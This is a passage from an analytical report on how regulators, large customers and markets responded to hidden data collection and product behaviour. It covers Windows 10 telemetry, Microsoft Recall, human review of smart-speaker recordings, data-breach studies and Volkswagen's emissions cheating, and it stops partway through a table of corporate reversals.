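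The CNIL, France's data protection authority, opened an inquiry into Windows 10 after press reports and letters from political parties. It carried out seven online inspections between April and June 2016 and served Microsoft with a formal notice on June 30. It published the notice three weeks later because the breaches were serious and affected more than ten million people in France.

Microsoft described the data at the Basic level as vital to running Windows, but the CNIL found that most of it was not directly necessary, according to Hunton's *CNIL Serves Formal Notice to Microsoft*. The CNIL also objected to an advertising ID that was on by default and let apps track people's browsing, and to a PIN system that accepted "0000" and allowed unlimited guesses. It gave Microsoft three months to comply.

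The maximum French fine was only €150,000, or about 1.5 cents for each French user, and a pending law would have raised it to €3 million. Reuters' *France Orders Microsoft to Stop Collecting Excessive User Data* (2016) called such fines paltry next to the revenues of large technology companies. But European authorities were already coordinating their inquiries into Windows 10, and the GDPR, due in 2018, would allow fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue, more than $3 billion for Microsoft. Having to defend the same practices under the GDPR was probably a much stronger incentive to change them than the French fine.

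### What changed afterward

On January 10, 2017, Microsoft's *Our continuing commitment to your privacy with Windows 10* (2017) announced a web page where people could view and delete their data, a new setup screen, and a cut in the data collected at the Basic level. Microsoft said the changes were "based on your feedback" and mentioned no regulator. The next day, the Swiss data protection commissioner (FDPIC) announced that Microsoft had agreed to his recommendations. According to the FDPIC's *Swiss Data protection commissioner concludes Windows 10 investigation* (2017), Microsoft had proposed the changes to the setup screens, the commissioner had amended them, and Microsoft would introduce them worldwide. The deadline from the French regulator, the CNIL, which had extended it at Microsoft's request, was ten days away.

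The timing of the changes fits the regulators' demands much better than it fits user feedback, though feedback may well have influenced the details. The CNIL closed its case in June 2017. Jacob (2017) reports in *Windows 10* that Microsoft had by then reduced the volume of data collected at the Basic level by almost half. Windows continued to work, so much of the data that Microsoft had called vital was evidently not essential.

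The new setup screen still had Full selected by default, so it is weak evidence of approval that Microsoft's *Your feedback is helping shape Windows privacy* (2017) reported 71% of customers "selecting" Full. Only two levels were left, so the other 29% had presumably chosen Basic. Over a quarter of users may therefore have preferred to send less data once the choice took one click, far more than the 3% or so who could have left Windows altogether.

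In October 2017 the Dutch data protection authority found that the Home and Pro editions of Windows 10 broke Dutch law. Microsoft did not explain clearly enough what it collected, so users could not validly consent, and the Full telemetry level collected app use, browsing in Microsoft's Edge browser and parts of handwritten documents. The authority also found that Microsoft collected data its documentation did not mention. According to gHacks' *Microsoft butts heads with Dutch DPA over Windows 10 Privacy*, the authority considered some of the data sensitive even at the Basic level. Microsoft disputed parts of the findings, though Mackie judged that its rebuttals mostly confirmed them.

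Another update, in April 2018, let users view and delete their diagnostic data. At about the same time, people installing Windows in the European Economic Area and Switzerland began to see a separate page for each privacy setting, with nothing selected in advance. Canadians were to get the same pages by the end of 2018, after their regulator had objected to the defaults. Users had complained all over the world, but Microsoft first offered this stronger form of choice where regulators had pressed for it or the GDPR applied.

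The Canadian investigators also found a fault that users were unlikely to notice. If someone accepted Cortana early in the installation and later switched speech recognition off, the setting stayed on. Microsoft reproduced the fault and promised to fix it and to delete the data of affected Canadians who did not consent to its use.

When the Dutch authority checked again in 2019, it found that Microsoft had kept its agreements and that privacy had improved. But the same tests showed that Microsoft was remotely collecting other data, possibly unlawfully, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator sees potential privacy breach in Microsoft Windows* (2019). Tom's Hardware's *Dutch Agency* (2019) reports that the Dutch authority referred the matter to the Irish authority, which supervises Microsoft in the European Union and said it would seek "substantive responses". Customers did not know about the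 new collection, so a market reaction could not have prompted this second case.

### One large customer

The Dutch government was also a customer and ran Microsoft Office on roughly 300,000 workstations. In November 2018 its Ministry of Justice and Security published an assessment of Office telemetry by the consultancy Privacy Company. The consultants reported that Office could record between 23,000 and 25,000 types of event, that Microsoft had not properly informed users, and that the data streams were encoded in a way customers could not inspect. They identified eight high risks to privacy.

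The ministry's office for managing software suppliers then negotiated with Microsoft on behalf of the whole central government. New contract terms in 2019 limited what Microsoft could use the data for and gave the government audit rights, and Microsoft added telemetry controls to the software. A second assessment that summer found that the desktop version no longer posed the eight high risks, although the mobile apps and web version still had problems. In November 2019 Microsoft announced it would offer terms based on the Dutch contract to its commercial customers worldwide. The same government office also commissioned a report on Windows 10 Enterprise from Privacy Company (2019).

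A household cannot hire consultants to decode telemetry or ask Microsoft for an audit, and it would gain too little to justify the cost. The Dutch government could spread that cost over hundreds of thousands of employees, and it dealt with Microsoft through one negotiator. It had legal as well as commercial power, because the GDPR made the ministries responsible for their employees' data. This gave them a reason to insist and made it hard for Microsoft to dismiss their request.

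### Recall

Microsoft retreated much faster over Recall, a feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds so users can search for anything they have seen on their computer. It announced Recall on May 20, 2024, and planned to ship it four weeks later, turned on by default, on a new class of laptops called Copilot+ PCs. Security researchers obtained early copies, and one of them, Kevin Beaumont, showed that malware could easily copy the database of text taken from the screenshots.

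On June 7, 18 days after the announcement, Microsoft made Recall opt-in and promised stronger encryption and a fingerprint, face or PIN check before anyone could open it. A week later it postponed the release. By comparison, European users of Windows 10 had waited almost three years for telemetry settings with no option preselected.

Microsoft changed Recall's default before releasing the feature, so no customer had left over it. No regulator had ordered the change either, although Britain's data protection authority had asked Microsoft questions. Researchers could examine Recall because it stored its data on the user's own machine, whereas Windows 10 sent telemetry to Microsoft in a form they could not read. Anyone could also understand the danger of a searchable record of everything on the screen. Microsoft lost little by changing this default, while cutting telemetry meant losing data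 that its engineers already used.

A US government review had criticized Microsoft's security in April, and the company's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress about the failures on the day Microsoft postponed Recall. That pressure may partly explain why the company acted so quickly. Microsoft had announced Recall openly, so the episode is only indirect evidence about hidden behavior. It suggests that criticism can work quickly when outsiders can inspect a product before its release.

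Microsoft released Recall to owners of Copilot+ PCs in April 2025. The messaging app Signal began blocking Recall's screenshots by default the following month. In early 2026 Recall was still available, but only on Copilot+ PCs and only to people who turned it on.

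## What changed after people learned that staff listened to smart-speaker recordings?

Smart speakers, which combine a loudspeaker, microphones and a voice assistant, send recordings to the maker's servers, so outsiders could not examine the devices the way they later examined Recall. The public first learned in 2019 that people listened to some of these recordings, and it learned this mostly from the listeners themselves.

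### What the reviewers heard

On April 10, 2019, Bloomberg reported that thousands of people listened to what customers said to Alexa, the assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers. They were employees and contractors, in places from Boston to Romania, who transcribed recordings to improve the software (Privacy International, *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?*). Some could see a customer's first name and location (Drozdiak and Turner, 2019, *Apple, Google, and Amazon May Have Violated Your Privacy*). Amazon replied that it reviewed "an extremely small number of interactions" (Newcomb, 2019, *The ‘Less Sexy Side’ of A.I*).

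Bloomberg mentioned similar review at Google and Apple, but neither company announced a change until July, when insiders gave reporters much more detail. A worker at a Google subcontractor showed the Belgian broadcaster VRT the system he used. VRT NWS reporters listened to more than a thousand clips for *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*. Some clips contained addresses, so the reporters could find the people who had been recorded and play the clips back to them. Google disclosed in its terms that it stored recordings, but not that people might listen to them.

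*The Guardian* published a similar account from an Apple contractor in late July. *Apple and Google Suspend Listening to Audio Recorded by Virtual Assistants* (Harding, 2019) reports that reviewers of recordings from Siri, Apple's assistant, regularly heard drug deals, medical information and sexual encounters.

Most of the clips VRT heard were deliberate commands, but the most damaging ones came from accidental activations, in which a device mistakes another sound for its wake word, the phrase that tells it to start recording. VRT counted 153 of these, or up to 15% of its sample, including bedroom conversations, family arguments and business calls. VentureBeat reported that the sound of a zipper or the word "Syria" could set off Siri.

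People who ask Alexa for the weather know that Amazon receives the request, but they may not know when a speaker has recorded an argument by accident. Visitors and children may never have agreed to any terms. Accidental recordings also undercut the companies' main reassurance, that speakers recorded only after the wake word. But part of the reviewers' job was to find out what had caused these recordings so that engineers could prevent them.

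Google said its reviewers heard only about 0.2% of audio clips. At that rate, they would hear about seven of the 3,650 clips made each year by a household that speaks to its assistant ten times a day. If 15% of those were accidental, as in the clips VRT obtained, reviewers would hear about one accidental recording from that household each year. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because VRT's clips were not a random sample.

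### Three responses

| Company | News broke | First change to human review | Default afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | April 2019 | Opt-out announced on August 2 | People may listen unless the user opts out |
| Google | July 2019 | Review paused from mid-July | People may listen only if the user confirms consent |
| Apple | July 2019 | Review suspended by August 2 | Apple keeps recordings only if the user opts in |

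Apple changed the most. It apologized in *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), stopped keeping recordings by default, and promised that only its own employees would listen to recordings from people who opted in. It continued to use computer-generated transcripts, so the change protected audio recordings more than the content of users' requests.

Google also apologized in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant*. It said that it stored audio only for users who had turned on a particular setting, and that it would exclude their recordings from human review until they confirmed the setting again. The setting's new wording told them that people might listen. Google added that the Assistant immediately deleted audio when it detected an accidental activation, but it had evidently not detected the activations behind the 153 clips VRT heard.

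The opt-out Amazon introduced in August was mostly a clearer explanation of an existing setting. Customers could already stop Amazon from using their recordings to develop new features, and the company told VentureBeat that this setting also kept recordings away from human reviewers. Newcomb had published directions to the same setting in April.

### Why Amazon kept review on by default

That autumn, Amazon's head of devices, Dave Limp, told GeekWire that the company had considered turning human review off by default but decided against it. He said that reviewing recordings from the first 90 days of Alexa's Hindi version had improved its accuracy by 30 to 35%. In Oman Observer's *Listening in?* (2019), he predicted that rivals that had switched to opt-in would improve more slowly, unless they had made a breakthrough that Amazon had missed. He also thought the press had reacted more strongly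 than users, who he said "continued to use Alexa."

Google and Apple needed recordings for the same purpose as Amazon, so the value of the data alone cannot explain why only Amazon kept its default. Apple had long promoted privacy as a reason to buy its expensive devices, so it had a valuable reputation to lose. Klein and Leffler expect firms in that position to behave honestly.

Google and Apple also faced more pressure from regulators than Amazon did. Hamburg's data protection authority opened an investigation into Google, which agreed to pause review in Europe for at least three months. The Irish authority, which supervised Google and Apple, questioned both. Luxembourg's authority, which supervised Amazon, had no immediate comment when Drozdiak and Turner asked. A Hamburg official doubted that Amazon's opt-out made the practice lawful, but his office was not Amazon's main regulator. Pressure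 from regulators may not fully explain Google's pause, because the Irish authority said Google had stopped in mid-July, before Hamburg announced its investigation.

Lost customers probably don't explain any of the three responses. Google and Apple acted too soon to have seen much effect on sales. Amazon had nearly four months of sales data after Bloomberg's report, but it acted only in the week when its rivals' suspensions were in the news. By then, a bill in Congress proposed fines of up to $40,000 each time an assistant recorded people in violation of the bill.

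### Did people stop buying speakers?

Limp had an interest in saying that customers did not mind, but shipment estimates seem to support him. The research firm Canalys estimated in *Global smart speaker market to grow 13% in 2020 despite coronavirus disruption* (2020) that makers shipped 125 million smart speakers in 2019, 60% more than in 2018. Strategy Analytics, another research firm, put the total at 146.9 million, up 70%, in *New record for Smart Speakers* (2020).

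China accounted for 64% of the growth that Canalys measured, mainly because of Baidu, Alibaba and Xiaomi, Chinese companies that the revelations did not involve. Outside China, shipments still grew quickly during the scandal, rising 29% from about 56 million to 73 million.

Discounts could have hidden a loss of demand. Amazon cut prices deeply and gave customers money off a new Echo when they traded in an old speaker, while Google gave speakers away through promotions with Spotify and YouTube. If the news made people less willing to buy, the companies could have kept shipments up by charging less, and their profit margins would have fallen instead. Shipment figures also don't show how many owners unplugged their speakers.

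Third-quarter shipments are weak evidence of the punishment that the theory predicts. Canalys estimated that Google shipped 3.5 million speakers from July to September, 40% fewer than a year earlier, according to Android Central's *Amazon dominates the smart speaker market while Google's sales fall 40%*. VRT's report appeared in July, but Google was already struggling by then. Baidu had overtaken it in the second quarter, according to Segarra (2019), *This Company Just Passed Google As No. 2 in Smart Speakers*. Amazon, which had the same scandal and made the weakest reform, shipped 10.4 million speakers in the third quarter, about 65% more than a year before.

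Google was also selling an old range of speakers and moving to the Nest brand, so retailers had good reason to run down their stocks. In the fourth quarter, with an updated Nest Mini on sale, Google shipped 12.5 million speakers, up 41%. The new product and the giveaways are a simpler explanation for the rise than Google's September apology, though the apology might have won some customers back.

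The 40% fall may not have happened. Google's third-quarter shipments rose by 16%, according to Strategy Analytics' *Smart speaker market grows 55% year-on-year to 3Q 2019* (2019). For the whole year, Strategy Analytics' market shares imply that Google grew by about a third, while Canalys estimated growth of 2%. These two estimates differ by more than the scandal could plausibly have changed Google's shipments, so they cannot show whether it had any effect.

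Before the reforms, even buyers who cared had little reason to switch between the three companies, because all three had people listening to recordings. This is almost exactly the situation Hirschman warned about, in which a whole industry shares the same fault.

### Did owners use them less?

The American broadcaster NPR and Edison Research surveyed about 800 smart-speaker owners in May 2019, after the news about Amazon but before the reports on Google and Apple (*The Smart Audio Report Spring 2019*). They surveyed another 815 in spring 2020 (*The Smart Audio Report Spring 2020*).

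| Owners who say they | May 2019 | Spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the speaker more than in their first month | 44% | 43% |
| Use it about the same amount | 35% | 40% |
| Use it less | 21% | 17% |
| Are bothered that it is always listening | 51% | 52% |
| Trust the makers to keep their information secure | 54% | 55% |

MarTech's *Privacy issues may be hurting smart speaker market growth* attributed the 21% in the first survey to worries about privacy, although the report gave no reason for the decline. Fading novelty is a better explanation. People who had owned a speaker for three months or less used an average of 11.7 of its functions a week, compared with 7.0 for those who had owned one for two years or more.

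The share of owners who used their speaker less was lower after the reports on Google and Apple than before. The average number of different tasks owners gave their speaker in a week rose from 9.4 to 10.8. The pandemic may explain part of that rise, since many Americans were staying at home during the second survey. Neither survey included people who had thrown their speakers out.

Many owners were uneasy but kept using their speakers. In June 2019, 54% of owners told Pew Research Center (2019) that they were at least somewhat concerned about how much data their speaker collected.

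Non-owners showed more signs of a backlash. The share who gave "always listening" as a reason for not owning a speaker rose from 58% in May 2019 to 66% in spring 2020. NPR and Edison also estimated that 14 million American adults became owners in 2018 but only about 7 million in 2019. The revelations may therefore have put off potential buyers, a group that Limp's remark about existing customers doesn't cover.

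Something other than backlash could explain both changes. The people most willing to buy a speaker had already bought one, so the remaining potential buyers were more reluctant. The ownership estimates also come from telephone surveys of about 1,000 people, with a margin of error of around 3 percentage points, and the entire increase in 2019 was 3 points.

### Settlements and fines

Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action over accidental Siri activations between September 2014 and the end of 2024. Apple had made $705 billion in profit since the start of that period (Michigan Public, 2025), so the settlement cost it about half a day's profit. The customers' lawyers had estimated that Apple might owe about $1.5 billion if it lost at trial.

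Owners could claim up to $20 per device for at most five devices. Those who claimed received about $8 per device in early 2026, according to OpenClassActions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* (2026). Only 2.19 million of an estimated 85.2 million eligible people, fewer than 3%, filed a claim. Eligibility required an accidental activation during a private conversation, according to Claim Depot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement*. Many owners would have had no way of knowing whether that had happened to them, so the low claim rate does not show that the rest did not care.

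Google proposed to settle its own case for $68 million. A court had not yet approved that settlement when Apple's payments went out, according to Particle.news' *Apple Sends Siri Settlement Payments*.

The FTC brought a case against Amazon in May 2023 for keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to delete data when parents asked. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, about 23 minutes of its 2023 revenue. The main charges concerned how long Amazon kept data, not the human review that caused the 2019 outcry.

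### Did the 2019 changes last?

More than five years later, Apple still kept recordings only from users who agreed to it, according to its *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025). Android Central's *Humans can review your Google assistant recordings again* reports that Google restarted human review in 2020, but only for people who opted in.

Amazon had never changed its default, and it later found new uses for the recordings. In September 2023, four months after the FTC's case, it planned to train Alexa's new AI model on real conversations. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, objected that customers should have to opt in first (EPIC, *Amazon will use real user conversations to train Alexa's AI model*, 2023).

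On March 28, 2025, Amazon removed "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", a setting that let some Echo speakers process speech without sending the audio to its servers. The company said the generative AI features it was adding to Alexa needed the computing power of its cloud, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*. This did not undo the 2019 reform, because Amazon had introduced the setting later and customers could still tell the company not to save their recordings. But doing so now disabled Alexa's personalization features, according to The Conversation (2025).

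Amazon defended the removal by saying that fewer than 0.03% of Echo users had turned the setting on, according to KIRO 7. That figure probably understates demand, because most Echo users could not have chosen the setting. It worked on only three Echo models, and only in the United States and in English, according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*. When Microsoft put its telemetry choice on the Windows setup screen, 29% of users chose to send less.

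No published sales or usage figures show customers leaving Amazon over the removal. The removal changed nothing for most Echo owners, because their speakers had always sent their recordings to Amazon.

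## Across many firms, how large is the penalty in sales and share price?

Records of individual customers are better evidence than the company-wide totals available for Facebook, Windows and smart speakers, but firms rarely share them. The closest available evidence comes from studies of data breaches, because a breach has a date and often a list of victims. Even so, Schlackl and colleagues reviewed 21 articles on reactions to breaches and found only three that tracked what victims of a real breach did afterward.

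### What customers did after a breach

One of the three, *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018), examines a multichannel retailer that lost the data of customers in one channel. Spending fell significantly among customers whose data was stolen, relative to those whose data was not. But customers also moved to the retailer's other channels, so it kept some of their business, and its most regular customers reacted least. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, report that the fall faded with time. As with the Facebook survey, the comparison misses any loss of business common to both groups.

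Few customers have had more to fear from a leak than the users of Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking extramarital affairs, whose records hackers took in 2015. The breach exposed everyone, so there was no unaffected group. Turjeman and Feinberg (2024), in *When the Data Are Out*, instead compared users with people who had joined earlier, at the same point in their membership. A man in his tenth week when the news broke, for example, was matched with earlier members in their own tenth week, before anyone knew of a breach. The online appendix by Turjeman and Feinberg gives the effects week by week, in percentage points:

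| Change in the share of users who | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted photos | +2.8 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Searched for other users | −0.3 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Sent messages | −1.4 | −2.4 | −1.9 |

Roughly 30% of users searched in a typical week, so about one in ten of those who would have searched did not. The site earned its money from messages. Michigan News' *Data breaches* (2019) describes an early version of the research, which covered 43,000 paying American men, and calls the drop in activity "surprisingly modest".

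The study reported only "hints" that users' behavior was back to normal by the third week, though it is often remembered as showing that it was. The hints are faint, since messaging had recovered by half a point and searching not at all. A conventional difference-in-differences estimate put both third-week drops at about 7 points, but Turjeman and Feinberg consider that method the least reliable of those they tried. Most users may also have stayed because their names had already leaked and leaving would not undo that.

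The third study had a longer follow-up and found a smaller effect. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) used transaction records from Zomato, an Indian food-delivery platform that lost customers' names, email addresses and passwords but not their payment details. Digital payments immediately fell by 9% relative to cash, and the gap was gone three months later. Customers who switched to cash were still placing orders, so this was not a 9% loss of sales. The numbers of customers joining and leaving barely changed, and those who usually paid digitally were less likely than others to leave. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects.

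Dominik Molitor of Fordham University found that a hotel firm's revenue fell for about two months after a breach exposed more than 380 million customer records, then recovered. The firm was probably Marriott, which disclosed a breach of that size in 2018. A dip this short does limited damage. If revenue had fallen by 10% for the whole two months, the firm would have lost less than 2% of a year's revenue.

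Hydari and colleagues found no fall in sales at the home-improvement chain Home Depot after it lost 56 million card numbers in 2014. They used 20 weeks of debit-card sales from 302 stores to compare the 188 within three miles of a Lowe's, a rival chain, with the 114 that were not. Customers who wanted to punish Home Depot could have switched more easily where a Lowe's was nearby, but those stores did no worse than the others.

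Despite the null result, the sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 15% fall at the stores with a nearby rival. The estimate for customer visits is tighter and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. If angry customers stayed at home instead of driving to Lowe's, stores with and without a nearby rival would both have lost sales, and comparing them would not have revealed the loss.

In one contrary result, annual sales growth fell by 3.2 percentage points at the average firm that lost customers' personal data in a cyberattack, according to *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks*, a 2018 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. That would take a firm from 8% growth to under 5%, which is a real cost. But firm-wide growth also reflects whatever else went wrong that year, so customers staying away is only one possible cause.

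### What breaches reveal about behavior a firm chose

Victims of a data breach often get a letter about it, because all US states require firms to notify them. Breach studies therefore measure only whether customers who already know about the problem care enough to leave and stay away. Firms send no such letter about hidden product behavior. If few customers leave for good after a breach, a firm should expect to lose even fewer over hidden behavior that its customers know about only from a news story they partly heard.

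People may be less forgiving of a firm that deceived them than of one that was robbed, and there is some evidence for this. *Protecting Consumer Trust in an Era of Data Breaches* (American Marketing Association, 2019) reports that customers feel violated when a company accesses their data, even if it never uses them, and become more willing to switch to a competitor. But this evidence concerns feelings and intentions, and stated intentions to leave have so far been a poor guide to whether customers do.

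A better reason for caution is that a breached firm wants to fix the vulnerability as much as its customers do. Once it has, the danger is mostly past and customers can sensibly return. A firm that profits from hidden behavior would like to continue, so its customers have a reason to stay away for longer. But a stolen card number threatens the customer's money, whereas telemetry or a reviewed recording usually does no visible harm. The first difference suggests a larger penalty for hidden behavior and the second a smaller one, and no study here shows which effect is larger. The breach studies are probably a decent guide to how quickly anger fades, but not to how much anger a deliberate deception would cause.

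### Reading the penalty from share prices

A share price should reflect business lost from people who never sign up, which doesn't appear in customer records, because the price depends on what investors expect the firm to earn from everyone in the future.

An event study estimates how much of a price change the news caused. Researchers first work out how a firm's shares normally move with the market, typically from about a year of daily prices. They then subtract the expected return from the actual one:

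abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return).

Here *β* is how strongly the shares respond to the market, and *α* is their average daily return when the market does not move. Suppose *α* is zero and *β* is 1.2. If the market falls by 1% on the day of the news and the shares fall by 6%, the expected fall was 1.2% and the abnormal return is −4.8%. For a firm worth $10 billion, the abnormal loss is $480 million.

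The method works only if the news was a surprise, nothing else important happened to the firm that day, and investors judged the consequences sensibly on average. They can misjudge a single case badly, as the quick recovery of Facebook's share price in the spring of 2018 suggests.

Data breaches cause modest falls in share price. Breached firms lose an average of 1.1% of their market value, according to the NBER summary. Axios reports that Morgan Stanley calculated a larger average fall, 4% after one day and 6% after a week, but the bank had picked five well-known breaches. Both figures include the costs investors expected from fines, lawsuits and repairs, which a firm would face even if every customer stayed.

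The reputational penalty is the fall in a firm's value after its misconduct comes to light, beyond fines, damages and the cost of repair. Economists cannot observe it directly, so they estimate it by subtracting the costs they can measure from the total fall in value. Any cost they overlook or underestimate therefore inflates the estimate.

### False accounts

The largest reputational penalties in this literature are for lying to investors. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, collected all 585 actions that US federal authorities brought over false accounts between 1978 and 2002. They added up each firm's abnormal stock returns on every day with news of its case, from the first sign of trouble to the final settlement, and found that the average firm lost 38% of its market value.

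Part of that loss was no punishment. Shares in a firm with false accounts are overpriced, and they would fall to their proper value when the truth came out even if nobody held a grudge. The researchers estimated this correction from the assets that each firm later wrote off. For the 384 firms with full data, the losses divide as follows:

| Part of the loss | Amount ($ billion) | Share of total |
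|---|---|---|
| Correction of the inflated price | 37.4 | 24.5% |
| Fines and shareholder lawsuits | 13.6 | 8.9% |
| Reputational penalty | 101.5 | 66.6% |
| Total | 152.5 | 100% |

The reputational penalty was about 7.5 times the legal penalties. For every dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, plus $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation.

When Karpoff and colleagues increased the multiple they used to estimate the price correction by 50%, the reputational penalty was still more than five times the legal one. The reputational penalty was larger among firms that survived the process, at $3.83 per dollar. About half of the 384 firms failed or left the stock market during the process, so their final losses are missing, which probably makes the estimate too low.

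The $2.71 includes higher borrowing costs, worse terms from suppliers and the time managers spent on the investigation, so it is not a measure of lost customers. A false balance sheet deceives investors, who can sell their shares in seconds, and lenders. Both can react far more easily than the owner of a smart speaker can. The sample also contains only firms that the authorities caught. Nobody knows how many were not caught, so the figures cannot show how well the threat of a penalty deters misconduct.

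Firms that spent money on research lost more reputation, as did firms with many intangible assets such as patents and brands, though the statistical support for each result is weak. Most technology companies match these descriptions. The results fit Klein and Leffler's theory that reputation matters most where contracts cannot spell everything out.

### Who suffers from the misconduct

The results for pollution are very different. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost significant market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties, which leaves almost no reputational penalty. The people harmed by a factory's pollution generally aren't its customers.

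These two studies are hard to compare because accounting fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides the victim. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) makes a cleaner comparison within one country and mostly one industry. Between 2001 and early 2011, British regulators normally kept an investigation secret until they had decided the penalty. They then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation together, so investors got all the news in one day. The researchers dropped cases that involved individuals, unlisted firms, leaks or other confounding news, which left 40 of the original 341.

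In 26 cases the firm had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable financial products. The shares fell 2.62% more than expected over three days, while fines and compensation came to 0.31% of the firm's value. That leaves a reputational penalty of 2.31%, more than seven times the payments. In the other 14 cases the victims were outsiders, as when a bank had poor controls against money laundering. The shares rose by 0.24%, indistinguishable from zero, even though the average fine was a little larger.

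The paper's summary puts the reputational loss at about nine times "the fines and compensation paid", but its figures for all 40 cases give nine times the fines alone and about five times the fines and compensation together. The result also depends somewhat on which cases are included. Armour and colleagues had excluded cases where news leaked early or other news could have affected the share price. When they put nearly all of these back, the fall for firms that had harmed customers or investors halved to 1.3% and was no longer significant in one of their two statistical tests. The difference between the two kinds of victim kept the same direction in every version of the analysis.

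| Misconduct | Who suffered | Reputational penalty |
|---|---|---|
| False accounts, United States | Investors and lenders | About 7.5 times the legal penalties |
| Financial misconduct, Britain | The firm's customers or investors | About 7 times fines and compensation |
| Financial misconduct, Britain | Outsiders | None detected |
| Environmental violations, United States | Mostly outsiders | Close to none |

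Misconduct costs a firm money beyond any legal penalties when the injured party trades with the firm and can change the terms. A cheated customer may leave or demand a lower price, and a cheated lender charges more interest. When the firm harms people who don't trade with it, they have no business to withdraw, and its customers keep buying because they got what they paid for.

Ten of the British cases involved mis-selling, the closest thing in the sample to hidden product behavior. Several firms had sold people investment policies that were meant to pay off their mortgages but were unsuitable for many of the buyers. Buyers could not easily have judged the policies for years, which makes them close to a credence good. These cases show that investors can punish a firm for a fault its customers cannot see, but here they did so on the day a regulator announced the fault, after an investigation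 that no customer could have carried out.

### When the users pay nothing

Facebook users are hard to place in that table. They deal with the company every day, so they are not outsiders, but they cannot demand a lower price because the service is already free. They can instead withdraw their time, attention and data. Advertisers pay Facebook and can bargain over price, but secret data collection did them no obvious harm and probably made their ads more effective.

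To punish the firm, users must therefore leave or use the service less, which gives advertisers a smaller audience to pay for. If 1% of users leave and the rest behave as before, advertisers have a reason to pay about 1% less. Some advertisers may also leave before the audience shrinks, to avoid appearing next to a scandal, but that reaction tends to end when the bad publicity does. An advertiser who discovered that audience figures had been inflated, however, could ask for its money back.

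The rule fits the other two cases fairly well. Households usually got Windows with a computer and had no terms to renegotiate, while the Dutch government had a contract and got its terms changed. The owner of a smart speaker is an ordinary customer and can refuse to buy another. A visitor whose argument the speaker records is an outsider, like the people downstream of the factory.

None of these studies tested a free service, so this extends the rule beyond their findings. If the extension is right, market discipline is weakest for firms that harm people who don't pay them and can't easily go elsewhere.

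### Volkswagen

Volkswagen has probably paid the largest penalty of any firm for concealed product behavior. From the 2009 model year, its diesel cars in the United States contained software that detected official emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during tests and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

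Drivers had no way of noticing the discrepancy. Researchers at West Virginia University, commissioned by the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, found it by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Regulators pursued the matter for more than a year before Volkswagen admitted what it had done. The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company on September 18, 2015, and within days Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

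Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value, or roughly €25 billion, in the two trading days after its emissions cheating became public. The scandal eventually cost the company more than €30 billion in fines, compensation, buybacks, repairs and legal fees. Karpoff, Lee and Martin's method of subtracting actual costs from the loss in share value therefore leaves no reputational penalty.

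That subtraction assumes that investors foresaw the costs, and for a single firm they may not have. Volkswagen at first set aside only €6.5 billion, and if investors had believed that figure, the reputational penalty would be over €18 billion. But they had good reason to doubt it, because American law allowed fines of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the roughly 480,000 cars in the first accusation. Expected legal and repair costs can therefore explain most of the fall, so the case is much better evidence of regulators' power than of customers'.

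Worldwide deliveries by the Volkswagen group, which also owns Audi, Porsche and other makes, dipped from 10.1 million vehicles in 2014 to 9.9 million in 2015, then rose to 10.3 million in 2016, when the group overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker. In the United States, sales of the Volkswagen brand fell by 12% between 2014 and 2016 while the market grew. But the company had stopped selling diesels there, which had made up about a fifth of the brand's American sales, and their absence alone could account for the decline. Discounts probably helped to hold up sales of the petrol models, so the company may have lost profit that the sales figures do not show.

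Volkswagen harmed both kinds of people in the table. The outsiders were everyone who breathed the exhaust. The customers had paid extra for a "clean" diesel and now had a car that was hard to sell. They had a strong grievance, but most would not need another car for years. The market could not compensate them, but American courts and regulators did, through a 2016 settlement worth up to $14.7 billion that included offers to buy back the cars.

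The economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated that the scandal also cost other German carmakers (BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart) several billion dollars in American sales. Some drivers switched to them from Volkswagen, but they lost more sales than they gained because buyers lost faith in German cars and moved away from diesel. Klein and Leffler expected a scandal to hurt other firms when buyers cannot tell who made the product, but here buyers knew which company had cheated. Because these rivals also lost sales, a study that used BMW and Mercedes-Benz as its comparison group would have understated Volkswagen's losses.

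## When has a backlash forced a firm to reverse course?

The average penalty for misconduct may be modest, but some firms have dropped a hidden practice within days of its exposure. Six reversals are well documented, although in most cases nobody counted the customers who left.

| Case | Hidden behavior | Who exposed it | Counted loss | What the firm changed, and how soon | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
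| Sony BMG, 2005 | Music CDs installed concealed software | A security researcher | No count | Stopped making the discs within two weeks | Yes |
| Facebook Beacon, 2007 | Other websites reported users' activity to Facebook | Users and programmers | No count | Opt-in after about three weeks, off switch a week later | Yes; Facebook closed Beacon in 2009 |
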